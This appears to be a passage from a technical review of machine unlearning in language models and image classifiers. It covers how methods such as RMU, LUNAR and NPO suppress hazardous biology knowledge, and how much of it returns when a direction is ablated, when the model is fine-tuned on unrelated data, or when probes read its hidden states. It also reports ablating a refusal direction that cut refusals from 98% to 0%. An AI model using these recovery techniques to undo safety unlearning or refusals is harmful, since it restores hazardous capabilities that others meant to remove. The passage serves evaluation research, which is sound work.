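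$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{reference}} [m_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} [m_0(x)]$$

Here $m_0(x)$ is the original output of one feed-forward block. The training loss, in the form given by *TULIP* (2026), is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \, \| m_\theta(x) - m_0(x) - c\,r \| + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \, \| m_\theta(x) - m_0(x) \|$$

where $c$ sets the size of the shift. As in RAd, each forgotten prompt moves by the same vector, so the differences between prompts remain in the target.

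In the basic version, training changes only the output matrix $W$ of this block. Everything that feeds into the matrix stays the same, so finding the best $W$ is a least-squares problem. Stack the inputs to the matrix for all tokens as the rows of $Z$, and the desired outputs as the rows of $T$. With a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the solution is

$$W = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top T$$

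Computing this inverse is expensive for a large block, so Shen and colleagues use gradient descent in practice.

The layer is chosen based on the replies that steering there produces. They should resemble "I apologize that I don't have access to this information", and not refusals for an irrelevant reason, such as danger. A vector computed from harmful requests could cause that kind of refusal, for example by making the model call a question about a contract unethical.

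Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR mainly on TOFU and on PISTOL, a set of questions about contracts between fictitious companies. Their deviation score uses ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer:

$$\text{deviation} = 100 \sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

Lower scores are better, and a model with an overlap of 0.05 on forgotten questions and 0.95 on retained ones scores about 7.1. Another metric, refusal quality, is the similarity between a reply and a set of good refusals. The strongest alternative was direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the answer it is meant to forget.

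| Llama 2 7B | Deviation, PISTOL | Refusal quality, PISTOL | Deviation, TOFU | Refusal quality, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 34.1 | 0.355 | 31.7 | 0.429 |
| DPO | 22.8 | 0.524 | 15.2 | 0.515 |
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 0.677 | 14.9 | 0.608 |

LUNAR also had a lower deviation on PISTOL than any of the alternatives in Gemma 7B (6.3) and Qwen2 7B (5.9). The paper reports improvements of 2.9 to 11.7 times on this dataset, but the highest figure comes from comparing LUNAR with the weakest method. Against the best alternative in each model, the improvement was about three to four times. On TOFU, LUNAR barely beat DPO in Llama 2. Shen and colleagues attribute its higher deviation there to refusals that repeat words from the question, which then count as overlap with the answer.

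LUNAR could also suppress common knowledge from pretraining, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The overlap with forgotten answers fell to zero in all three models, while the overlap with retained answers was about 0.98 in Llama 2 and Qwen2 and 0.86 in Gemma.

The retrained reference model had a much worse deviation score than LUNAR, although it was never trained on the forgotten data. When asked for the date of a forgotten contract, it gave a wrong date, while LUNAR's model replied that it could not determine the date. Made-up answers can share words with correct ones, which raises the deviation score. A refusal may well be more useful than an invented date, but a low deviation score does not mean that a model resembles one that never learned the fact.

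### What a low training loss means

The weights affect all of these losses only through the activations at the chosen layer, so training leaves later layers unchanged, along with any facts they store. The methods also freeze most of the earlier weights. In Zephyr, RAd and RAb change one matrix in each of three layers out of 32, and basic LUNAR changes a single matrix in the whole model.

Training could reach a low loss without removing any knowledge, even from the matrices it changes. Suppose a model kept all its original weights and gained a few neurons that recognise hazardous text and add $c\,u - h_0(x)$ to the stream. The activation would be $c\,u$ on hazardous text and unchanged on other text, so both terms of RMU's loss would be zero. Removing the added neurons would restore the original model.

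Training may not find this solution, and it may damage some stored knowledge. But the loss would be the same either way, because it doesn't measure what knowledge remains in the weights. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that RAd and RAb may only be "superficial masking", which blocks access to knowledge without removing it.

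## How much knowledge returns when the suppression is undone?

Researchers measure how much knowledge an unlearned model has kept by undoing the suppression and testing it again. If the right answers return after a change that could not have taught them to the model, the model must have kept that knowledge in some form. Most of these tests concern RMU, and most count right answers to WMDP's biology questions.

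### The share of the gap

Let $A_0$ be the original model's accuracy, $A_u$ the accuracy after unlearning, and $A_r$ the accuracy after someone has tried to undo the unlearning. Then

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_r - A_u}{A_0 - A_u}$$

In one test on Llama 3 8B, RMU lowered the model's score from 73.2% to 28.0%. Removing one direction from the activations raised it to 53.9%, recovering 25.9 of the 45.2 points lost, or 57%.

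The share recovered is still 57% after correcting for lucky guesses. A model that knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores $k + (1-k)/4$. Solving for $k$ gives 64%, 4% and 39% in place of the three accuracies.

The lower baseline matters more. A reference model might beat 25% by using general knowledge of biology, which an unlearned model that writes gibberish can't do. If the reference model scored 40%, only (53.9 − 40)/(73.2 − 40), or 42%, of the hazardous knowledge would have returned. The rest of the gain would come from general knowledge.

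### Removing one direction from RMU models

The 2024 research note that described RMU as flooding the stream with "junk" also introduced the test that later work repeats. The researchers estimated the vector that RMU trains the model to add by taking the difference in mean activations between the original Zephyr 7B and its RMU version on the same hazardous prompts. They computed one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then prevented the RMU model from writing along either. Its output changed from gibberish to mostly coherent sentences, and it recovered about 71% of the gap with the original model on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

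They divided RMU's effect into a shallow part, which clearing the stream undoes, and a deeper part, which remains. They guess that the deeper part remains because clearing the stream doesn't restore what neurons used to write there. RMU changes what neurons write but not what they respond to. Suppose a neuron used to add $(0, 2)$ to the stream on questions about viruses, and RMU has changed this to $(9, 0)$, where the first entry is the junk direction. Projecting out that direction leaves $(0, 0)$, so the neuron's old contribution is still missing. Their first attempts to check this explanation were inconclusive.

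In *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, duahaulaplanh (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and got similar figures. The biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, so duahaulaplanh averaged them into one. Removing it recovered 74.2% of the biology gap and 65.8% of the cybersecurity gap, while removing a random perpendicular direction recovered almost nothing. But the cybersecurity gap was small, and accuracy there rose only to 32.2%, about seven points above guessing, compared with 50.6% for biology.

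The junk direction seems to depend on the model's knowledge of the topic. The sparse-autoencoder features that contributed to it in the RMU model included ones for infectious diseases and medical imaging, while the corresponding features in the original model concerned subjects such as programming and statistics. This makes sense if the RMU model has to detect hazardous text before it can disrupt its own activations.

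duahaulaplanh attributes the missing 25–35% to changes spread across the weights. Subtraction alone can't establish that, because the suppression may use more than one direction. Removing one further feature, for medical conditions, raised biology accuracy by another 1.1 points. MMLU accuracy also rose by 0.7 points, so part of even this small gain may be general.

### Does the original model supply the answers?

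Researchers computed these directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, which knows the answers. A single fixed vector is a poor way to pass on those answers, since it is the same for every question and can't indicate B for one and D for another. Copying activations separately for each question could pass them on.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026) showed in *Representational Inertia* that such copying can be misleading. They replaced the RMU model's residual stream at one layer with the original model's stream for the same question, and accuracy on the biology questions rose to 63%, close to the original's 65%. They then gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order. The combined model's answers came from the copied activations. It chose the letter that was right in the original model's version 61% of the time, and the letter that was right in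 its own version only 13% of the time.

For a cleaner test, Sharma and Trivedi computed a direction from the unlearned model alone, by subtracting its mean activation on MMLU questions from that on biology questions. Removing this direction raised accuracy from 31.0% to 48.9% for the RMU model and from 24.1% to 39.4% for a model unlearned with ELM, another method that edits only a few layers. These gains close roughly 53% and 37% of the gap to the original model's score, which was measured on the full question set. MMLU rose by only 0.9 and 2.4 points, and random vectors of the same length did not help. The unlearned models had therefore kept some usable knowledge, which Sharma and Trivedi describe as partial and dependent on the method.

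### Six unlearned models under the same tests

In 2026, a researcher compared six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. One used RMU, and another used ILU-RMU, which adds a penalty meant to make forgetting survive later fine-tuning. NPO, short for negative preference optimization, trains a model away from its original answers, and NPO-ILU adds the same penalty. GradDiff raises the prediction error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. IDK-AP trains the model to answer "I don't know" while preserving its answers to other questions.

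The first test checked whether the models were simply refusing to answer. The researcher looked for a refusal direction in each model and checked it on held-out harmful requests. Only ILU-RMU had a clean one. Ablating it lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 0% but recovered no biology knowledge, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In that model, refusal and forgetting evidently work through different mechanisms. The test provides little evidence about the other five models, some of which were too incoherent to measure refusal in. IDK-AP no longer refused harmful requests, although the original Llama refused 98% of them.

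The second test removed the mean difference between the original and unlearned activations, as in the 2024 note. The third fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions before and after each test, with the share of the gap in brackets.

| Method | Direction removed | Trained on arithmetic | MMLU before and after arithmetic |
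|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 → 53.9 (57%) | 28.1 → 69.5 (92%) | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 → 57.9 (61%) | 34.0 → 57.8 (61%) | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.6 → 56.4 (64%) | 26.8 → 49.3 (48%) | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 → 42.1 (19%) | 35.2 → 40.4 (14%) | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| GradDiff | No confirmed recovery | 26.4 → 54.1 (59%) | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | No confirmed recovery | 27.2 → 44.3 (37%) | 54.7 → 57.1 |

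Matched control directions and random directions produced no significant recovery in the second test, and removing the real direction left MMLU accuracy about the same. For four of the methods, the researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging and reported only the best, which tends to overstate recovery.

Training the RMU model on arithmetic from GSM8K raised its biology accuracy by 41 points, even though GSM8K contains no virology. The model's general knowledge got slightly worse during this training, so a broad improvement can't explain the gain. A broad improvement can explain the result for GradDiff, because further training repaired a broken model and more than doubled its MMLU accuracy, which had started at chance.

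LUNAR, which steers a model towards "I don't know" when asked about material it is meant to forget, is also reversible. In a separate experiment, changing the activations brought back many suppressed answers without access to the original model.

### When a right letter is not a recovered answer

WMDP scores don't show whether a model can explain its choice, and NPO and NPO-ILU produced incoherent text even when their scores rose.

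The researcher who compared the six models therefore read a small sample of the explanations generated after the direction was removed, for questions whose answers had changed. In the RMU model, the reasoning supported 40% of the recovered answers, gave no support for 23%, and contradicted the answer or made no sense for 37%. For ILU-RMU, the figures were 47%, 10% and 43%.

The same models also had trouble explaining answers that were right both before and after the intervention, so it would be wrong to conclude that more than half of the recovery was spurious. The reasoning supported 63% of these stable answers in the RMU model and 60% in ILU-RMU. The RMU model gave contradictory or incoherent explanations for 37% of both its recovered and its stable answers, compared with about 7% for the original Llama. Much of the incoherence therefore comes from unlearning and remains after the attempt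 to undo it.

Guessing probably accounts for some of the unsupported answers. If a model scores 53.9% by answering 38.5% of the questions correctly using stored knowledge and guessing on the rest, correct guesses add 15.4 percentage points. About 29% of its correct answers would then have no good reasons behind them.

### Recovering invented facts in five languages

Free-form answers about invented people avoid several of these problems, since a model can't guess the details from general knowledge or by favouring one answer letter. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU's questions into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on the facts, then trained the models to answer "I don't know" about 1% of the invented authors. A separate language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the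 correct answer. When Qwen was taught the facts and made to unlearn them in English, its score on the forgotten authors fell from 93 to about 3.

To find a direction that would undo the suppression, the researchers made a second unlearned model that had forgotten different authors. They compared its activations with those of the model that still knew everything, using only English questions about those other authors. The direction therefore came from the general effect of unlearning, and the questions used to compute it contained none of the facts the researchers hoped to recover.

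Subtracting this direction restored about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also brought back some answers in the other four languages, most of all in Chinese. Random vectors gave much smaller and less consistent gains. Two other unlearning methods showed a similar pattern. Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best on the forgotten questions, so they present the figures as an upper bound on what this kind of steering could recover. Each forget set covers only two authors.

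For the same question, the activations before and after unlearning stayed close through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones, which is consistent with the recovery of knowledge. Unlearning in one language could also leave answers available in another. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in German scored 90 on German questions, and unlearning in English lowered that score by only 41 points.

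This is the best evidence of masking among the tests that remove or subtract a direction. Its weakness is that the models learned the facts through brief fine-tuning, not pretraining, and knowledge learned in these two ways may respond differently to unlearning.

### Relearning from data without the answers

Fine-tuning is a powerful way to test for hidden knowledge, but it can also teach the model new information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection and recommends that tests introduce as little new information as possible.

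In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to make Llama 3 8B forget a large set of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the set and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event gives little help with another, so good results on the remaining fifth suggest that the model had kept those facts rather than learned them during retraining.

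They also tested retraining on two control models. The first had never learned a set of invented birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% after retraining on some of them, so the procedure taught it little about the others. The second was built so that its knowledge was certain to survive. They stored birthdays in the first half of its layers, froze those layers, and trained only the second half to hide some of the dates. Accuracy on the hidden dates was 35% after this training, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

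For facts from pretraining, RMU and the two other methods tested had a "recovery rate" of at least 88%. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored 73.2% and the unlearned model started at 28.0%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that retraining raised the unlearned model to 64.4%, closing 81% of the gap. A model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 34% in this example.

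The result was different for birthdays the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it stayed below 35% for the other two methods, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts may make some unlearning methods look more effective than they would be on knowledge from pretraining.

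*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses paragraphs that discuss a forgotten concept but omit direct answers to the test questions. It treats any recovery as a sign of suppression. This inference is weaker than Deeb and Roger's, because related facts in the paragraphs can help a model work out an answer.

The text's topic may not be what matters most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined earlier results in which text closer to the forgotten topic brought back more knowledge. Models had been trained for one pass through datasets of different sizes, so some got more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for each dataset and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of closer text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored answers about as well as text about Harry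 Potter.

Sentence structure may matter more than whether the retraining data contains the forgotten information. In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was made to forget the full names of ten TOFU authors. In one case where the unlearning was well trained, training the model on other questions about those authors restored none of the names, even though the questions could contain them. Training it on questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in …?" about different authors brought the names back within a few updates. Those questions can't have taught the model the missing names, but they may have undone a learned tendency not to answer that kind of question.

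The retrained reference model is the natural control for tests that do use the forgotten data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes retraining models on a tenth of the forget set and measuring the shortest prefix they need to complete an answer. After the same amount of training, answers became easier to extract again from a model unlearned with RMU, while the reference model, which had nothing to recover, remained hard to prompt in this way throughout.

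### Why unrelated training can reverse forgetting

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied how much forgotten knowledge returns in two-layer networks small enough to inspect. They trained each network to recognise several combinations of inputs, made it forget one, then trained it only on the others.

Two of the methods hardly changed the weight patterns that encoded the forgotten combination. The first, gradient ascent, raises the error on the forgotten data. The second trains a copy to detect the combination better, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Within 60 passes of unrelated training, the networks could again detect at least 80% of the forgotten cases in 46% of runs with the first method and 83% with the second. No run reached that level with a third method, which trained a new network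 to match the old one on the other combinations.

The weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during unlearning, so the reversal was not just random drift undoing a small change. For the second method, the average fraction of the movement that lay along this path was between 0.96 and 1.00, compared with about 0.42 for a random move in four dimensions. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the combinations share features, so training on some of them restores features that the forgotten one also uses. Arithmetic training may have restored the RMU model's biology knowledge in a similar way, by pushing the weights back towards their original values after a small and unstable change, though a language model is far more complicated.

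### Masked, shifted or damaged knowledge

A recovered score could mean that the knowledge was present but masked, that the intervention changed which answer the model chose without restoring knowledge, or that unlearning had damaged some of the knowledge and masked the rest.

A shift in which letters the model prefers can't explain the larger recoveries. If right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that picks letters without regard to the question scores about 25%, not 54% or 70%. Another possible explanation is that clearing the junk from the residual stream lets the model reason again, and it may then know enough general biology to rule out wrong options. This could account for part of every WMDP recovery, but not for the names and other details that Xiang and colleagues recovered.

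The gap that remains after one intervention may include intact knowledge that another can recover, though it is often taken for damage. In the six-model comparison, removing one direction from the RMU version of Llama recovered 57% of the gap, while arithmetic training recovered 92%. Most of what the first intervention missed was therefore still in the model.

Another experiment by Sharma and Trivedi leads to the same conclusion for Zephyr. After RMU changed three consecutive blocks, the model's score on the biology questions fell from 65% to 30%. Restoring the original weights of only the first block raised the score to 63%. Restoring only the second raised it to 62%, and only the third to 47%. If the edits had destroyed knowledge that only the first block held, restoring the second could not have brought the score so close to the original. Either the blocks held copies of the same knowledge,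 so that one intact copy was enough, or very little was lost from any one of them.

Low recovery is harder to interpret. After IDK-AP training, the two tests recovered only 19% and 14% of the gap. The training may have damaged the knowledge, or it may have masked it in a way neither test undoes. Deeb and Roger point out that their own method of retraining a model on some facts might not reveal the others if each fact were hidden in a different part of the weights.

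## Can the forgotten answer still be read from the hidden states?

A probe seems to be a more direct test for hidden knowledge than removing a direction or retraining the weights, because it doesn't change the model. It is trained to predict the answer from the model's hidden states, which are the residual-stream vectors at each layer, but it can learn the answer from its own training data instead.

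### Directions the output layer ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues base their theorem on the fact that adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. For example, a model with a two-entry residual stream and a three-token vocabulary might have the unembedding rows $(2, 1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The stream $(1, 0)$ then gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, while $(1, 5)$ gives 7, 6 and 5, and softmax turns both into the same probabilities. If the model recorded an answer only in the second entry, nobody could tell from its output.

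In general, let $W$ be the unembedding. A unit vector $v$ is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if

$$\min_\lambda \max_i \left| (Wv)_i - \lambda \right| \le \varepsilon$$

so a step of length 1 along $v$ changes every logit by nearly the same amount $\lambda$, give or take $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the answer, $C$ the prompt and any text written so far, and $Z$ the next token the model samples. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the final hidden state into

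$$h = \bar h + (\mu_S + \zeta)\, v + \xi$$

where $\bar h$ is the average state, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for the answer $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. They assume that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both $C$ and $S$, and that $\zeta$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$. Then

$$I(S; h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

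Here $I$ is mutual information and $N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, which for a Gaussian equals its variance. If $\mu_S$ is Gaussian with variance 9, $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hidden state contains at least 1.15 nats (1.66 bits) of information about the answer, while the output contains at most 0.0009 nats.

The first bound holds because the projection onto $v$ is the signal $\mu_S$ plus independent noise, and $h$ contains at least as much information as its projection. The second holds because changing the answer from $s$ to $s'$ changes the logits by $(\mu_s - \mu_{s'})\, Wv$, and softmax cancels the part common to all logits. The remaining change is at most $\varepsilon\, |\mu_s - \mu_{s'}|$ in each logit, which is too small to alter the probabilities much.

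These assumptions cannot hold exactly in a real network. A transformer computes $h$ from $C$, so fixing the prompt leaves no noise in $h$. The sampled token then depends on the answer only through the prompt, so $I(S; Z \mid C)$ is zero even for a model that always answers correctly. The assumption about $\xi$ also rules out a second copy of the answer, encoded along other directions, that the output might reveal. The basic argument holds without the bounds, because whatever a model encodes only along an insensitive direction can't affect its output.

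The theorem proves that such a gap can exist, but a particular model may not have one. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and a residual stream with 4,096 entries. An exactly insensitive direction would have to satisfy 32,000 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which usually have no solution except zero, though some directions may be nearly insensitive. Image classifiers have far more room for such directions. A ResNet-18 with ten classes computes ten scores from 512 features, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on any score. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses such a direction to construct a classifier whose outputs exactly match a retrained model's, although a linear probe can tell the two models' features apart.

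### Training a new decoder at each layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden answers in language models by training a new decoder at each layer. Each decoder has the same form as the unlearned model's unembedding and starts from its weights. They trained it to produce the answers from the hidden states on 80% of the forget-set questions, then tested it on the other 20%. They call this generative probing because the decoder generates free text.

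One question in MUSE's news set asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) and SAM (NPO trained to withstand small changes to the weights) answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, respectively. Decoders at layer 28 of all three models gave 2005.

On MUSE, the decoders recovered a significant amount of verbatim text at several layers. On questions about the MUSE articles, every method scored higher when a decoder read the final layers than at the output. On TOFU, almost every method leaked more from the hidden states than from the output. On WMDP's biology questions, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero at the output, but decoders recovered substantial hazardous content from all three.

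The model's output retained more of the forgotten material than the ordinary scores suggest. These scores measure the output on MUSE's news set, without any probe. SURE is a method from research on how rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning.

| Llama 2 7B | Verbatim text | Questions about the articles | Best of 64 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 |
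| GradDiff | 22.5 | 53.4 | 93.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 92.0 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 38.7 | 88.7 |

The last column estimates how much of the right answer appears if someone samples 64 replies and keeps the best. By that measure, the unlearned models still revealed most of what the original did, so their output probabilities still contained the answers. The same was true on TOFU, where the original model scored 84.3, NPO 75.9, SimNPO 76.4 and RMU 96.7. Some of the information the decoders recovered from these models may therefore have also been in the output, and the theorem describes a different situation. The experiments also did not measure how insensitive the unembeddings were.

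### Why RMU passes one probe and fails another

Of these methods, RMU gives the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. *The WMDP Benchmark* found that linear probes at each layer of an RMU model did poorly at picking one of the four options. Yet generative probing recovered substantially more from RMU than from SimNPO or NPO.

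A multiple-choice probe reads one position and produces four scores, so RMU can defeat it by disrupting their ranking. A generative decoder reads the hidden state at every token of the answer. Each state also reflects the tokens before it, so once the decoder has written the first part of a technical term, the later states contain information about that part that can help it write the rest. RMU's training may also leave differences between token activations, because some versions of its loss constrain only the average activation over a text.

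The four-option probe and the generative decoder are both linear in the hidden state, so the decoder's greater power comes from its size. On Zephyr, the probe has about 16,000 weights, while the decoder, which covers 32,000 tokens, has about 131 million. The decoder can extract information that the probe misses, but it can also learn much more from its training questions.

### What the probe may have learned for itself

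Testing a probe on held-out questions stops it from repeating answers it saw in training, but it can still use related ones. If the 80/20 split of TOFU's forget set was random, the decoder was trained on about 16 of each author's 20 questions and tested on the rest. One question may ask about the profession of an author's father, and another may mention that profession while asking about the author's themes. The decoder could then answer the second correctly using what it learned from the first.

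Prior knowledge causes a similar problem. A decoder for hazardous biology can draw on the general biology that the model was supposed to keep. On MUSE, even a model retrained without the articles can answer some of the questions about them, so only part of a decoder's score there can come from forgotten knowledge. The MUSE set is also small, with 80 questions for training and 20 for testing, so each test question accounts for five percentage points.

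A retrained reference model would help with both problems. If its hidden states let the same decoder answer as many held-out questions, the answers must come from the decoder's training or from general knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original but not with a retrained one, which on TOFU would have required only one more fine-tuning run. Their results are good evidence that hidden states can yield more than a model's usual reply, but without that control they don't show how much of the difference is retained knowledge.

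### Image classifiers that forget in the last layer

Researchers have run this control more often on small image classifiers because retraining them takes little compute. They make a classifier forget a whole class, such as aeroplanes, then freeze its features and train a new linear layer on all the classes, including the forgotten one.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can appear to have forgotten a class when only its last layer has changed. Gao and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods to just the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0.01% or less with every method, and accuracy on the other nine stayed above 93%. The features were identical to the original model's, so they had lost no information.

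In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around their mean, and the class's weight vector in the last layer points towards that mean. Gao and colleagues proved that if the features stay fixed, raising the error on class $k$ turns its weight vector around:

$$w_k = -(1 - \gamma)\, \mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Pictures of aeroplanes now get a low score for "aeroplane" but still form their own cluster. Even when the methods could change all the weights, the weight vector for the forgotten class ended up badly misaligned with its class mean.

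Gao et al. and Yong et al. both probed CIFAR-10 models that had forgotten one class. Every model in the table except the originals had an output accuracy below 0.5% on that class.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class, Yong and colleagues | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class, Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.2% | 94.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 45.1% | 77.4% |
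| SCRUB (trained to diverge from the original on the class) | 46.0% | 74.8% |
| UNSIR (damaged with noise, then repaired) | 54.2% | 85.3% |
| SSD (dampens selected weights) | 70.2% | not tested |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | not tested |
| POUR-P (projects the features) | 83.4% | not tested |
| NegGrad+ (raises the error on the class) | not tested | 67.1% |
| Random labels for the class | not tested | 92.5% |

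In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a probe recognised the class 77% of the time in models that had never seen a picture of it (second row). Probe accuracy of 70% to 83% therefore doesn't show that a model with 0% accuracy at the output still holds what it learned about the class.

### When a retrained model still recognises the class

Cai, Kim and Joo (*Forgotten but Recognizable*, 2026) studied this effect in 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes. A probe recognised forgotten classes better in models retrained without them when the original model had been more accurate. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the probe's accuracy was 75.5% on a retrained model's features and 4.6% on those of a network with random weights. The features therefore came from training on the other classes. A network that learns to separate cats, ships and lorries learns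 about edges, textures and shapes. These also separate aeroplanes from everything else, and the probe's own training supplies the missing label.

Cai and colleagues conclude that deleting a class's data doesn't delete the class from the features. This matters if a face-recognition service has to prevent someone from being identified, because anyone with the service's features and photographs of that person can train a classifier to recognise them. But the deletion still meets the usual standard if the class is no more recognisable in the unlearned model than in one retrained without its data.

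The probe's score therefore needs the retrained model as its lower end. If $P_0$, $P_u$ and $P_r$ are the probe's accuracies on the original, unlearned and retrained models, the share of the removable information that survives is roughly

$$\frac{P_u - P_r}{P_0 - P_r}$$

In Yong and colleagues' experiment, this gives 72% for POUR-P, 56% for Amnesiac, 47% for SSD and 2% for SCRUB. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it gives 91% for random labels and negative values for SCRUB and NegGrad+. A negative value means that the probe recognised the class less accurately than it did in a retrained model. Some methods therefore leave a good deal of information in the hidden states, but the raw accuracies overstate how much.

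The formula doesn't work when retraining barely changes the probe's accuracy. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe recognised that class 75.0% of the time in the original model and 85.2% in the retrained one. On that scale, no score for an unlearned model could be evidence that it retained the class.

The two studies also report different figures for the retrained model, 45% and 77%, although they used the same kind of network and the same dataset. One possible reason is that they trained their probes for different lengths of time. Yong and colleagues stopped after ten passes with a small learning rate, which may have left their probe undertrained. Whatever the cause, a control from one paper can't serve as the baseline for another.

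A single retrained model may also be unusual, so Yong and colleagues trained ten from different random starts. They measured how similar two models' features were on the forgotten class, on a scale where 1 means the same up to rotation and scaling. Pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84. SCRUB scored only 0.52 against them, even though its probe accuracy nearly matched a retrained model's. Such a mismatch shows that unlearning did not reproduce retraining, but not necessarily that the class survived. UNSIR, for example, scored 0.02 because it had wrecked the features, and its accuracy on the other nine classes was only 28%.

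### A signature shared by memorized texts

The class probes learn what an aeroplane looks like from labelled pictures. For text, Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, wanted a probe that could not succeed just by learning the words of a passage. They paired each text that a model can recite, such as the MIT software licence, with a paraphrase in the same style that the model had not memorized. They then trained a linear probe on all pairs but one and tested it on the remaining pair, so the probe could succeed only by finding something that memorized texts have in common.

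A probe might also succeed because two versions of any legal text are easy to tell apart. Rupa and Andy repeated the test with two unmemorized paraphrases of each text and subtracted the probe's accuracy on these from its original accuracy. The remaining gap averaged 0.35 across the layers of Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral 7B. On the same texts, the average gap was 0.19 for an untrained Pythia-70M and 0.32 for the trained one. But the untrained model's gap peaked in the first layer and vanished by the last, while the trained model's peaked at 0.64 in layer 4 of 6. Training on real text evidently produced most of the signal in the deeper layers.

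The direction this probe reads does not make the model recite the memorized texts. When Rupa and Andy projected it out at layer 4, the gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, though the signature had partly returned by layer 6. The model kept reciting, and the log-probability of the memorized texts fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, which lowers a token's probability by about 11%.

The paper's best evidence about unlearning comes from a tiny transformer that had memorized fixed continuations for nine prefixes. The researchers trained it to imitate a second network, which had seen the same prefixes with a different continuation each time and so had nothing to memorize. After this training, the first network's lowest probability for a memorized continuation fell from 0.98 to 0.00003. A probe still picked out the memorized prefixes with an accuracy of 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 in the second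 network. The second network is the right control, and the difference is large. This shows that the first network's hidden states still distinguish the prefixes it once memorized, but not that the continuations themselves can be read from those states.

The evidence from Pythia-70M is weaker. The probe's last-layer accuracy was 0.929 before unlearning and between 0.857 and 0.929 after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU or a method that teaches refusals. These figures match 12 and 13 correct answers out of 14. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best result from five layers, the 95th percentile was also 0.929, so a probe can reach that accuracy by chance.

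The signature may also depend on how a model learned a text. A probe trained on texts that Pythia-70M had memorized in pretraining scored at chance (0.50) at most layers when tested on a sentence the model had learned through fine-tuning. Benchmarks that fine-tune invented facts into a model may therefore be a poor guide to what a probe would find for pretraining data.

### Does scattered knowledge predict recovery?

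Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a measure that needs neither a trained probe nor an attack. They take a question about a concept, replace the names that identify it, and subtract the second hidden state from the first:

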